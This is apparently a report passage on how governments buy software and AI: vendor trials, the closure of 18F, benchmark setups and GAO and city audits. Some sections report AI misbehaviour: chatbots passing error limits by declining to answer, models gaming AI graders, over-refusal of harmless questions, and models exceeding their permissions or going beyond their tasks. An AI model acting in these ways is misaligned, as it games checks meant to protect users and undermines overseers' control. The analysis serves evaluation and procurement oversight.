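| D | $2,177 | 242 | 7 | 17 hours |
| E | $5,177 | 527 | 16 | 54 hours |
| F | $5,684 | 474 | 5 | 40 hours |

The cheapest of the six vendors was the best on nearly every measure, and an outside programmer also found its code the most readable. Jørgensen would probably have rejected its bid as suspiciously low. Choosing the lowest bid would have picked the right vendor among these six, but among all 16 it would have favoured the one that asked for $99. Jørgensen had not been able to tell vendor A from vendor E by their ratings, résumés and proposals.

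vWorker had also begun to offer trials, in which each invited vendor did the same first piece of a job for pay. None of the 176 jobs that used them failed, compared with 14% of other jobs. At the usual rate, about 25 would have failed, so this wasn't luck. But clients who are willing to pay for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. The trial jobs attracted only about two bidders each instead of the usual ten. That could mean that weak vendors stayed away, or that good ones didn't want the trouble.

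The one randomised test was less encouraging, because freelancers' performance in a trial task mostly didn't predict how well they did the job. In *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*, Jørgensen and Grov (2021) invited 57 freelancers with good ratings to do a two-hour trial. They randomly assigned the 36 who passed to submit either an hourly or a fixed-price proposal, and accepted eight of each. The trial may still have helped keep out people who couldn't do the work at all.

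Two hours is far shorter than the minimum of one to two weeks that Jørgensen had earlier recommended, with a task vague enough that vendors need to ask questions. At 18F's rates, a two-week trial with a team of nine would cost the claims agency about $84,000 per vendor. Trials with four vendors would cost about $334,000, or less than 3% of a $12 million budget. They would be worth the cost if the vendors were as unequal as the telecom company's.

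Vendors can game a trial by using their best developers for it and weaker ones afterwards, or by understating the hours they spent. To limit the swapping of developers, the agency could require the vendor to keep two or three key people on the job, a clause that 18F allows for. A short coding task may also now reveal little about a vendor's staff, because AI tools may be able to do much of it. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30 to 40% on a three-day trial task set for eight machine-learning consultancies, but those are 2025 models, and newer ones are much more capable.

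18F thought past code was a far better guide to performance than contests between bidders. This doesn't quite contradict Jørgensen, whose six vendors had supplied ratings and résumés but not code. An agency could use both methods, and it is unclear which predicts performance better.

The experiment by Jørgensen and Grov is also the only randomised evidence here on payment. Hourly pay seems to have led to lower costs than fixed prices, but not to a better product or a better way of working. This tempers the Norwegian survey's finding that hourly projects benefited clients far more often. But with eight jobs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A job for one freelancer also leaves less to discover during the work than a claims system does, so flexible payment has less chance to help.

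### In-house teams and the end of 18F

A government with its own developers doesn't need a contract for the work they do. According to Code for America's *Why Government Websites Often Struggle to Meet People’s Needs*, some work that governments contract out would be cheaper or more efficient to do in-house, but agencies lack the staff. This matches the early Bajari–Tadelis result that buyers do better to produce complex things themselves. Neither source measured whether this holds for government software.

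18F built software as well as advising on contracts. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) suggests that it was best known for helping the tax authority build a website where people could file their returns for free. In October 2024, 18F began replacing the system that case managers use for children in the care of the Office of Refugee Resettlement. The old system often broke down, and some children's medical records had been lost.

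The replacement was due to take two years, but 18F lasted four more months. On 1 March 2025, GSA sent dismissal notices to about 85 employees. An official called the office "non-critical" in an email, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025). Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reports that a GSA spokesman said the agency would keep supporting the administration's efforts to modernize government technology. Former staff appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases.

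They also saved the guides on an unofficial website. An updated edition of the state handbook, *De-risking Custom Technology Projects* (Carnahan, Hart and Jaquith), was before Vermont's legislators in April 2025. The closure shows a risk of relying on an in-house team. A new administration can close the team overnight, and the agencies that team was helping must find someone else to finish the work. The closure is little evidence of whether 18F's methods worked.

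### The Defense Department's software route

The US Defense Department has had a separate route for buying software, called the software acquisition pathway, since 2020. Programs that use it write shorter requirements documents and sign agreements with users about how the users will take part in development. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made the pathway the preferred route for all software in weapon systems.

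Only three of the weapon programs reviewed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported using the software route, up from none the year before. One was an infantry combat vehicle, which used it for additional software alongside its main development effort. The other two, for satellite ground software and military GPS receivers, switched to it after reaching the five-year limit on a different fast route. The review covers some of the department's most expensive weapons, so it misses smaller programs that use the software route.

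Another 48 programs reported using modern methods such as agile development but stayed on other routes. The requirements rules for those routes generally don't include agile principles, so these programs risk ending up like the Norwegian projects that used agile methods with a fixed scope. GAO has recommended changing the rules, but the department had not done so by July 2026. On 3 December, GAO warned in another audit, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, that the military services' latest reforms of requirements risk missing their goals.

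The department's business software, for work such as health care and logistics, shows that describing a program as agile guarantees little. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 programs. All 11 that were actively developing software reported using agile methods, but three of them didn't use the required measures of progress and customer satisfaction. Since January 2023, costs had risen for 12 of the 24 programs, by a median of $173.5 million, and seven had fallen behind schedule, by a median of 15 months. GAO's summary doesn't give these figures separately for the agile programs, so those programs may have done better or worse than the figures suggest.

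These ways of buying may become harder to evaluate. The White House budget office announced in early 2026 that it was taking steps to close the IT Dashboard, the website whose ratings Carril used, as did Liebman and Mahoney. Agencies have moved to reporting only what the law requires, and in August GAO was still trying to learn what that would include.

### Open-ended bills, accountability and skilled staff

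A ceiling of $5.9 million limits how much the claims agency can spend, but the agency could reach it with only half the system built. Defenders of hourly pay reply that the agency sees working software every two weeks and can stop giving the vendor tasks. If a team of nine was useless and the agency took three months to notice, it would lose about $490,000 and keep the code. 18F also pointed out that a vendor that bills for false hours risks paying triple damages. That deters a vendor from inventing hours, but not from working slowly.

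The agency must also be willing to stop. Officials in Queensland and Canada went ahead with payroll systems despite clear warnings, and a product owner who has promised a new search to 2,000 caseworkers may do the same.

Critics can also object that without a full list of requirements, an agency can never show that a vendor has broken its contract. The quality plan only partly meets this objection, because it lets the agency reject insecure or undocumented code but not a well-tested feature that nobody needs. The contract relies on the product owner to prevent such features, which gives one official a great deal of discretion. The Hungarian evidence is a reason for caution wherever officials might use that discretion to favour a friend.

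Choosing a vendor by discussion, without scores, also looks easier to challenge in a bid protest. 18F expected short proposals to reduce protests, because a company that has spent less on its bid has less reason to contest a loss. That is plausible, but 18F gave no figures.

Each contract takes so much work that contracting offices try to award as few as possible, as Mark Lerner explained in the Belfer Center's *Government tech projects fail by default* (2020). This gives officials a reason to avoid small contracts. Judging by Carril's estimate for small contracts, a few extra awards would add little to the cost of a $12 million project, but the contracting office has to do the extra work and gets no credit if the software turns out well.

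The shortage of skilled staff is the hardest objection to answer. In GAO's 2026 review, 40 of 48 weapon programs reported workforce problems. One had lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. An agency in that position may have nobody who can spend every day with a vendor's developers or judge their code.

Buying at a fixed price still takes skill, since Queensland's officials had to define a payroll system and test it. But a fixed price gives an unskilled agency some protection against high costs, and the Norwegian projects can't show whether such an agency would do better without a fixed price.

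## Writing requirements and acceptance tests for AI systems

An acceptance test for ordinary software usually has a yes-or-no answer. A caseworker either can or can't find a claim by name and date of birth, and a search that works on Monday will work the same way on Tuesday. Suppose the agency wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions about their benefits. The chatbot would run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to answer in ordinary language.

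A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a test can measure only how often it is right. Many questions are also open-ended. A claimant who writes "my hours were cut, what should I do?" could get several good answers and many bad ones, and the agency can't list them all in advance.

An AI system's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the software. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that helps doctors detect tumors. If a new guideline lowers the recommended age for screening, the program starts to receive scans of younger patients, which may look different from the scans it learned from. A new benefit formula could lower the chatbot's accuracy in the same way. Using a system can also change its inputs. For example, students who know that a program grades their essays may start to write to suit the program.

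The vendor may also want to replace the model during the contract. OpenAI was publishing research on its GPT-5.6 Sol model in late July 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by mid-November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. An agency that froze the model for three years would miss savings like this, but if it lets the vendor swap models, it will end up using a system it never tested.

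All of this makes it more likely that the specification will have to change, which in the Bajari–Tadelis model strengthens the case for flexible payment. It also leaves more of the system's quality untested, and a vendor on a fixed price can save money by skimping there.

### A chatbot that passes by not answering

The agency tests two chatbots on the same 1,000 questions. Its contract allows at most 2% of the answers a chatbot gives to be wrong. When a chatbot doesn't answer a question, it refers the claimant to the phone line.

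| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 900 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 27 | 3 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 3% | 1% |
| Correct answers | **873** | **297** |
| People sent to the phone line | 100 | 700 |
| Result under the contract | Fails | Passes |

System B passes because the limit applies only to the questions it answered, but it may still be the better system. Choosing A saves 600 phone calls and causes 24 more wrong answers, so B is better if a wrong answer does more than 25 times as much harm as a phone call. A wrong answer that stops a family from applying for food assistance might do that much harm, though one about office hours doesn't.

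This assumes that the phone staff never make mistakes. If they also get 3% of their answers wrong, A leads to 30 wrong answers in total and B to 24. A wrong answer would then have to be 100 times as bad as a call for B to be the better choice, even without counting the people who give up on hold.

A vendor can usually make a system like A more cautious. Suppose A declined the 50 questions it was least sure about, and 12 of its 27 errors were among them. It would then answer 850 questions with 15 wrong, or 1.8%, and pass the 2% limit. The agency would get 835 correct answers, only 38 fewer than before. But a vendor that loses its payment for errors, and gains nothing from answering, has no reason to limit the additional refusals to 50.

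Declining to answer questions also makes it easier to pass by luck. A system that really gets 3% of its answers wrong has about a 4% chance of passing the 2% limit if it answers 900 questions, but about a 20% chance if it answers only 300.

The agency might respond by requiring the chatbot to close at least 90% of questions, counting a question as closed when the claimant leaves the chat without asking for a person. A vendor could meet this target by replying to every question with a link to the benefit rules and hiding the "talk to a person" button behind three menus. Most claimants would give up, and the vendor could report 940 closed questions out of 1,000 without helping anyone.

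A better contract would count correct answers per 1,000 questions and set a separate limit on the most harmful errors. Caseworkers would then have to grade the answers, which would take about 83 hours per 1,000 at five minutes each. A large agency could spare that time, but it would have to repeat the grading every time the vendor changes the model or Congress changes the benefit.

### When declining is the right choice

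Real models differ as much as A and B do. Kalai and colleagues, most of them OpenAI researchers, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a model the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, and so reward guessing. OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models from that year, which it had tested on short and deliberately difficult factual questions:

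| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The second model declined half the questions and lost almost no correct answers, because it would have got nearly all of those questions wrong. In the chatbot example, B avoided 24 errors by declining questions but lost 576 correct answers. The agency can check whether a cautious system's withheld answers are mostly right or mostly wrong by making it answer every question during the trial and grading the answers it would otherwise have withheld.

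Models also refuse some questions that they could answer, because the questions look dangerous. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that only sounded harmful. A benefits agency should expect some harmless questions of this kind, since a claimant may ask how to keep an application secret from a violent husband, or whether payments continue during drug treatment. A general test of accuracy probably contains few such questions, so the agency would have to write its own.

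### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

When a vendor tunes a chatbot to stay under a 2% error limit, a gap in the agency's contract becomes a gap in the chatbot's objective. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems can't foresee every situation that matters, for much the same reasons that contract writers can't.

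Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the reward gives it no reason to go around. A human worker with the same instruction would avoid the vase, because people interpret an employment contract in the light of law and custom, which fill in much of what it leaves out. Because the robot has only the reward, they concluded that developers would need to build something that fills these gaps as law and custom do for people. They also applied the multitask model to AI, where a system strongly rewarded for what its designers can measure will neglect the rest.

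A caseworker whose boss asked for an error rate below 2% would still know that the job is to answer people's questions. The chatbot may meet that target without doing the job, and the vendor's engineers may never notice because the system passes its test. This can happen without bad faith, whereas vendor C in the earlier example knew that its system would be hard to use.

The comparison was stronger in 2018 than it is now. Current language models have learned from so much human writing that they can fill many gaps the way a person would, and a developer can instruct a chatbot to be helpful as well as accurate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". The improvement may not be steady. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the next version in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that it solves extremely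 hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. If that is right, a vendor that upgraded the agency's chatbot to the newer version could have made it more intelligent but less useful.

### Benchmark scores as contract terms

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. The score depends on how the tester runs the model as well as on the model itself. Officials may still be tempted to use a benchmark as a requirement because a published score, like a price, is something a losing bidder can't easily dispute.

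ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. A contract that required "at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the setup would leave it unclear whether this model qualifies.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference in its report on the previous version. (ARC Prize is the organization that runs the benchmark.) Under the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The testers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

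| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. With the adapted setup and no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard setup. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 for a full run instead of $26,000 to $50,000.

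OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score.

An official who relied on the press could easily have compared the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. TNW admitted making the same comparison.

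ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapted one to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. An agency needs a score from the setup it will use. If its privacy rules don't let the vendor keep anything between requests, the 70.3% score may be the better guide. A contract that uses a benchmark should therefore name the model version, the setup, the effort level and the spending limit. A specification this detailed will be out of date after the next release.

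Even then the agency would know only that the model is good at puzzle games. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that this problem is getting worse. AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. To measure it, they have begun giving AI agents long, messy projects and asking experts to judge the results. In the first round, the agents had to do open-ended AI research, and the experts unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

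If the three researchers are right, models are improving fastest at the skills that an agency can most easily put into an acceptance test. Test scores would then keep rising while performance on the untested part of the job lagged behind. But their evidence so far comes from research papers, which are much more demanding than advice on benefits, and the first agents they tested predate GPT-6.2. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models.

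Code can pass its tests without being ready to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code METR checked was ready to use. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code, which the projects' tests didn't check for. Today's models are far more capable, so these percentages are out of date, but the same tests would still miss any such problems.

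Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If a hospital had written the company's accuracy figure into its contract, the tool would have met the requirement while missing most of the patients it was meant to identify.

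A model may also learn to pass the test without meeting the requirement behind it. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. To avoid 83 hours of grading, an agency might well have another model grade the chatbot's answers, which would expose it to this problem. It could check the AI grader by having caseworkers grade a random sample of the same answers and measuring how often the two agree.

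Vendors test for related behavior. OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra often went beyond its task. Both reports could be accurate because they cover different versions, but an agency can't assume that a result for one version applies to the next.

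Mowshowitz is one reviewer, and the reactions he collected are not a representative sample. Still, he judged most of them negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making the models nice to work with. The model they were describing had just come second in Artificial Analysis' ranking, so it resembles software that meets its requirements but annoys its users.

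### Complying with a checklist

Governments can add requirements about fairness, transparency and data to the contract, but a vendor can comply with those narrowly too. Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard research group to find ways to follow the wording of a World Economic Forum checklist for buying AI while defeating its purpose. Most of the methods the group found involved reading a requirement as literally as possible.

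A vendor can avoid explaining how its system reaches decisions by claiming the system is too complex to explain. An official without technical training may accept this, although in many areas a simple model that anyone can inspect is just as accurate. A vendor can also supply the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data but leave out how many had weak immune systems, which matters a great deal if the program decides who gets a vaccine first.

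Equal error rates can hide unequal treatment. Zick and colleagues describe a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It is wrong equally often about Black and white people, but its errors label Black people as high risk and white people as low risk. The benefits chatbot could also treat groups unequally and still pass a test that compared only error rates. For example, it might get 2% of answers wrong in both English and Spanish, but its English errors might promise people too much while its Spanish errors told eligible people not to apply.

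Requiring a caseworker to approve every answer wouldn't fully solve this. According to the same paper, research shows that people rely too much on a program's recommendations, sometimes because the program seems intelligent and sometimes to save effort.

Zick and colleagues conclude that a checklist helps experts remember what to check but can't replace them. The shortage of skilled staff therefore remains a problem, and it is probably more serious for AI than for other software. A caseworker can see that a search takes nine screens, but would need more than an afternoon with a chatbot to notice that its errors mostly affect one group.

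### Why AI might make buying easier

There is a good case that AI solves more of these problems than it creates, because the agency can try a finished model on real work before it pays for anything. Custom software does not yet exist when evaluators score the bids, but they can give a chatbot last month's questions and read its answers.

Such a trial costs very little. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. If each question needs 5,000 tokens of benefit rules and a 500-token answer, 1,000 questions would cost $60. Even if reasoning made the model's output ten times longer, the total would be $240. By comparison, a two-week trial with a software team would cost about $84,000 at 18F's rates.

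This removes much of the problem of vendors C and D, whose proposals looked the same. If the agency can see the quality of both systems beforehand, it can safely let the vendors compete on price, and having more bidders becomes an advantage again.

A trial that uses last month's questions won't cover new ones that come up next year, and claimants will ask different things once they know that a chatbot is answering. Cheap tools can also avoid the usual safeguards. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that city employees could acquire free or low-cost AI without the checks that apply to larger purchases.

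Switching may also be easy. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within a few points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index. If the chatbot gets worse, the agency could move to another company's model in weeks, whereas Queensland was stuck with its payroll system. A vendor that knows this has less power to overcharge for changes and more reason to keep quality up, even on points the contract doesn't cover.

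GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 99.9% to 62.7% without the features that OpenAI had built for it. If an agency designs its chatbot around one company's way of storing reasoning, a rival model may likewise do badly in the same system. Keeping the system neutral makes it easier to change suppliers but may reduce performance. Either way, the agency has to repeat its tests before it switches.

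AI also makes custom software cheaper to write. A developer could build three versions of the claims search in a few days and let caseworkers try them before anyone writes a requirement. Correcting a bad screen after delivery should also cost less, so there would be less to negotiate.

AI prototypes could strengthen the case for fixed prices by making specifications less expensive to write. In the earlier example of a complex system, cost-plus was the better choice because a fuller specification cost another 3 million. If AI prototypes cut that to 1 million, the agency could expect to gain 8.2 million by writing the fuller specification and fixing the price, compared with 7.2 million under cost-plus. Bajari and Tadelis's reasoning would still hold, but it would now support the fixed-price contracting that the White House ordered in April 2026.

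How much AI lowers the cost of a specification depends on what made it expensive. Queensland's officials needed to understand 24,000 combinations of pay rules, and even with AI, someone has to decide what the rules mean when they conflict. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities do, and government purchasing looks like a good example. Buyers should also be careful with the most striking claims about cheap software. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim in its title to argue for independent evaluation.

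### Evidence that would decide between the two views

If the optimistic view is right, the system that wins a trial will still be the better one a year later. An agency can test this more easily with chatbots than with most software, because it can run two at once and assign claimants to them at random, which it can't do with two payroll systems.

The agency should then compare claimants' outcomes, such as the share of those eligible for a benefit who were receiving it 60 days later. If that share was around 80%, the agency would need about 6,500 eligible claimants in each group to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, a number a large agency could reach quickly. If the chatbot with the better trial score often helped fewer people, trials would be a poor substitute for close supervision after the award.

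Model changes need a separate check. The agency could keep a private set of test questions and grade the system's answers before and after each model replacement. If scores almost never fell, officials could let vendors upgrade freely. Frequent drops would justify requiring a new acceptance test for each replacement, under a contract that pays caseworkers or outside experts to do the grading.

For custom software, the most informative figure would be the price of change orders. If AI has made revisions cheap and vendors could still lose the work, that price should fall along with the cost of coding. If it doesn't fall as coding gets cheaper, labor was never the main reason for the price, and the agency is still paying extra because the vendor lacks competition once the contract is signed.

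## Audits and interviews on how governments have bought AI

GAO's April 2026 audit covers 13 AI purchases by the US Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. They also interviewed officials at these agencies and at the Commerce Department.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the audit can't show how common any problem is. It also includes little about how well the systems worked, because GAO thought it was too soon to tell which ways of buying would work best. The audit is most useful as a record of what officials said they had been unable to do.

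### Thirteen federal purchases

One of VA's purchases was software to help assess veterans' benefit claims, the closest real counterpart to the claims system in the earlier examples. The team had too few technical experts and struggled to decide which factors to score the vendors on. If those factors measure quality poorly, a price-weighted contract is likely to go to the vendor with the lowest price or the best-written proposal. Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

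FEMA, the disaster agency within Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help communities plan how to reduce damage from future disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so the team used an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms the team could add, and officials couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. By February 2026 FEMA had stopped using the tool. GAO doesn't say why, so the lack of required testing may not have been a factor.

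Senior VA leaders said a team might settle for a contract that doesn't fit because an ordinary one can take two years to award, with approvals alone taking up to a year. OpenAI replaces its models so often that a specification written around one of them would be many versions out of date before the vendor started work.

FEMA also bought a system that estimated damage to buildings from aerial images, but didn't obtain the rights to share the results with other federal and state agencies. Sharing them would have been useful in a disaster. Officials noticed that the model had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those it was trained on. They told the vendor but left no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months, and by February 2026 it had retired this system too.

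VA was quicker to drop a program that a vendor had built to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. It ended the project in January 2023, before the program went into regular use, because the program didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. The project would count as a failure in many databases of software projects, even though ending it saved VA from paying for years for something it didn't need.

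VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention, but the officials didn't write down what they had learned from this one. None of the four agencies required its staff to do so. Officials at all five said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI. GAO recommended that the four agencies start collecting lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

### Requirements that came too late

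Maven is a Defense Department program that uses AI to find potential targets in images of the ground, which people then assess. The department wanted it quickly and at first paid for it without well-defined or documented requirements. Maven's officials used agile development and expected vendors to deliver something every week, but found they couldn't hold vendors to this because the contracts didn't set clear requirements.

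Maven's officials had specified too little, as Queensland's officials had with their payroll system. They are now adding measures of model performance to the next contracts so they can compare what vendors deliver with what users need. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger contracts, much like the paid trials Jørgensen recommends.

A contract can be strict about results and still leave the design open. The claims agency could require a chatbot to answer at least 850 of last month's 1,000 questions correctly, and let the vendor decide how. But officials at all five agencies said they had difficulty defining requirements and choosing tests. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet, because AI services vary so much.

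GSA has begun testing AI models through USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to models from several companies. Its staff run the same tests on the leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

Some of the cost of AI comes after the purchase. When the Army wanted targeting software for a new infantry combat vehicle, it received proposals that included license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have totaled more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles, and the Army turned those terms down. An award based only on the purchase price would have ignored the fees.

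### Agreements outside the normal rules

Some of the largest AI deals don't follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the federal purchasing rulebook. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It used other transaction agreements, which Congress allows certain agencies to make for purposes such as research and prototypes. The FAR generally doesn't cover them. The Air Force developed its own chatbot with help from the Wright Brothers Institute under a different kind of agreement, for transferring technology between the government and outside partners.

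These agreements can attract companies that don't normally sell to the government, such as those unwilling to set up a special accounting system or give up rights to their technology. Officials have to decide for themselves which protections to include, and GAO had earlier found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. If one of these projects disappoints its users, the FAR's rules on specifications and awards are unlikely to be the reason.

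Agencies also get AI as part of other products they buy. GSA bought software to track maintenance of its buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer-support chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. This saved GSA a separate purchase. But an agency that never wrote a requirement for a chatbot has nothing to test it against, and may not notice if its answers get worse.

### Cheap and free tools in seven cities

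City governments buy AI even less formally. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers found participants through personal contacts because officials were reluctant to talk to strangers. The sample leans toward large cities.

In one city's formal process, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then invited the top three vendors to give demonstrations. But city employees can often skip this process by using a government purchasing card for anything below a set price, and some AI tools avoid it because they are free or donated. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without changing its terms.

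When a city bought AI below the price threshold, it accepted the vendor's terms of use unchanged. An IT leader in one city said that hardly anyone could see what departments bought below the threshold. Johnson and colleagues concluded that governments most often acquire AI outside the formal process. The nineteen interviews show that this can easily happen, though they can't establish how often it does.

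Rigid specifications and lowest-bid awards can therefore explain problems in only part of the AI market. When an employee signs up for a free chatbot, nobody writes a specification or compares bids, and the vendor writes the contract. Price still affects the choice, because a free tool is much easier to get than a better one that costs $50,000.

A procurement director in one of the cities explained that price thresholds are a way to sort purchases by risk. This makes sense for chairs, since a $200 chair can't do much harm, but it works badly for AI. If a caseworker uses a free chatbot to summarize 30 claims a day, or about 7,500 a year, and 2% of the summaries leave out something important, 150 claims a year would be affected. Carril's finding that US agencies do better with simple procedures for small contracts may not apply here, because the price of a free tool is a poor measure of the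 harm it could do.

The caseworker might also give confidential information to the vendor. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool whose vendor could have used private conversations to improve its models.

### What cities didn't ask and vendors didn't answer

One city bought a chatbot without considering that it might give false answers, and the subject never came up in its conversations with the vendor. Cities often rely on an IT review that covers security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems, and the reviewers usually assume that software does what its makers programmed it to do. Many of the officials learned what AI could do from salespeople, who didn't volunteer basic information about its problems.

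Even when cities asked the right questions, some vendors refused to say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. One privacy specialist said that when vendors did report performance, her department couldn't tell whether the numbers were good.

Vendors also added AI to products that cities already depended on, and several cities struggled to turn the new features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but software that a whole department runs on is harder to give up.

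Whether a purchase went ahead depended partly on whether someone in the city could refuse it. In one city, every AI purchase needed the IT director's approval, and she rejected one after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could raise the same objections but had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead.

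Johnson and colleagues didn't interview any vendors, who may sometimes have had good reasons to refuse. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not know what data the model was trained on. The vendor of a gunshot detection system is harder to excuse. It gave the city neither an evaluation of the system's performance nor advice on how to carry one out, so city staff had to develop their own measures. Many of the employees thought that monitoring should be the vendor's job, but a vendor has little reason to publish results that might lose it the contract.

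Three of the seven cities have set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as paid ones. One runs its review through a central purchasing system it had used for years, so staff are fairly confident of catching any AI that departments want to buy. Elsewhere, IT staff often hear about a purchase only after a formal tender has begun, so they may never hear about a free tool.

### New York City's business chatbot

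In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules, using Microsoft's AI service. By the following March, reporters had found that it told businesses they could do things that were illegal. For example, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online as a pilot, and the city strengthened the warnings that its answers might be wrong. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it functionally unusable and said he planned to shut it down.

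The city decided to end the project 22 months after evidence of the chatbot's illegal advice became public. It could have switched the chatbot off at any time, so better contract terms alone wouldn't have helped. A limit on harmful errors, agreed before launch and checked every month, would have made it harder to keep calling the chatbot a pilot. But officials in Queensland had such a limit for their payroll system and changed it when the system was about to fail.

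### A dollar per agency

The US government has also deliberately bought AI at prices close to zero. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, under which it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of all federal agencies. That August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT for $1 each. Google then offered its Gemini tools for 47 cents per agency, according to GSA, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1.

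An agency could in principle have bought all three for $2.47. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, which gave about 3.4 million people access.

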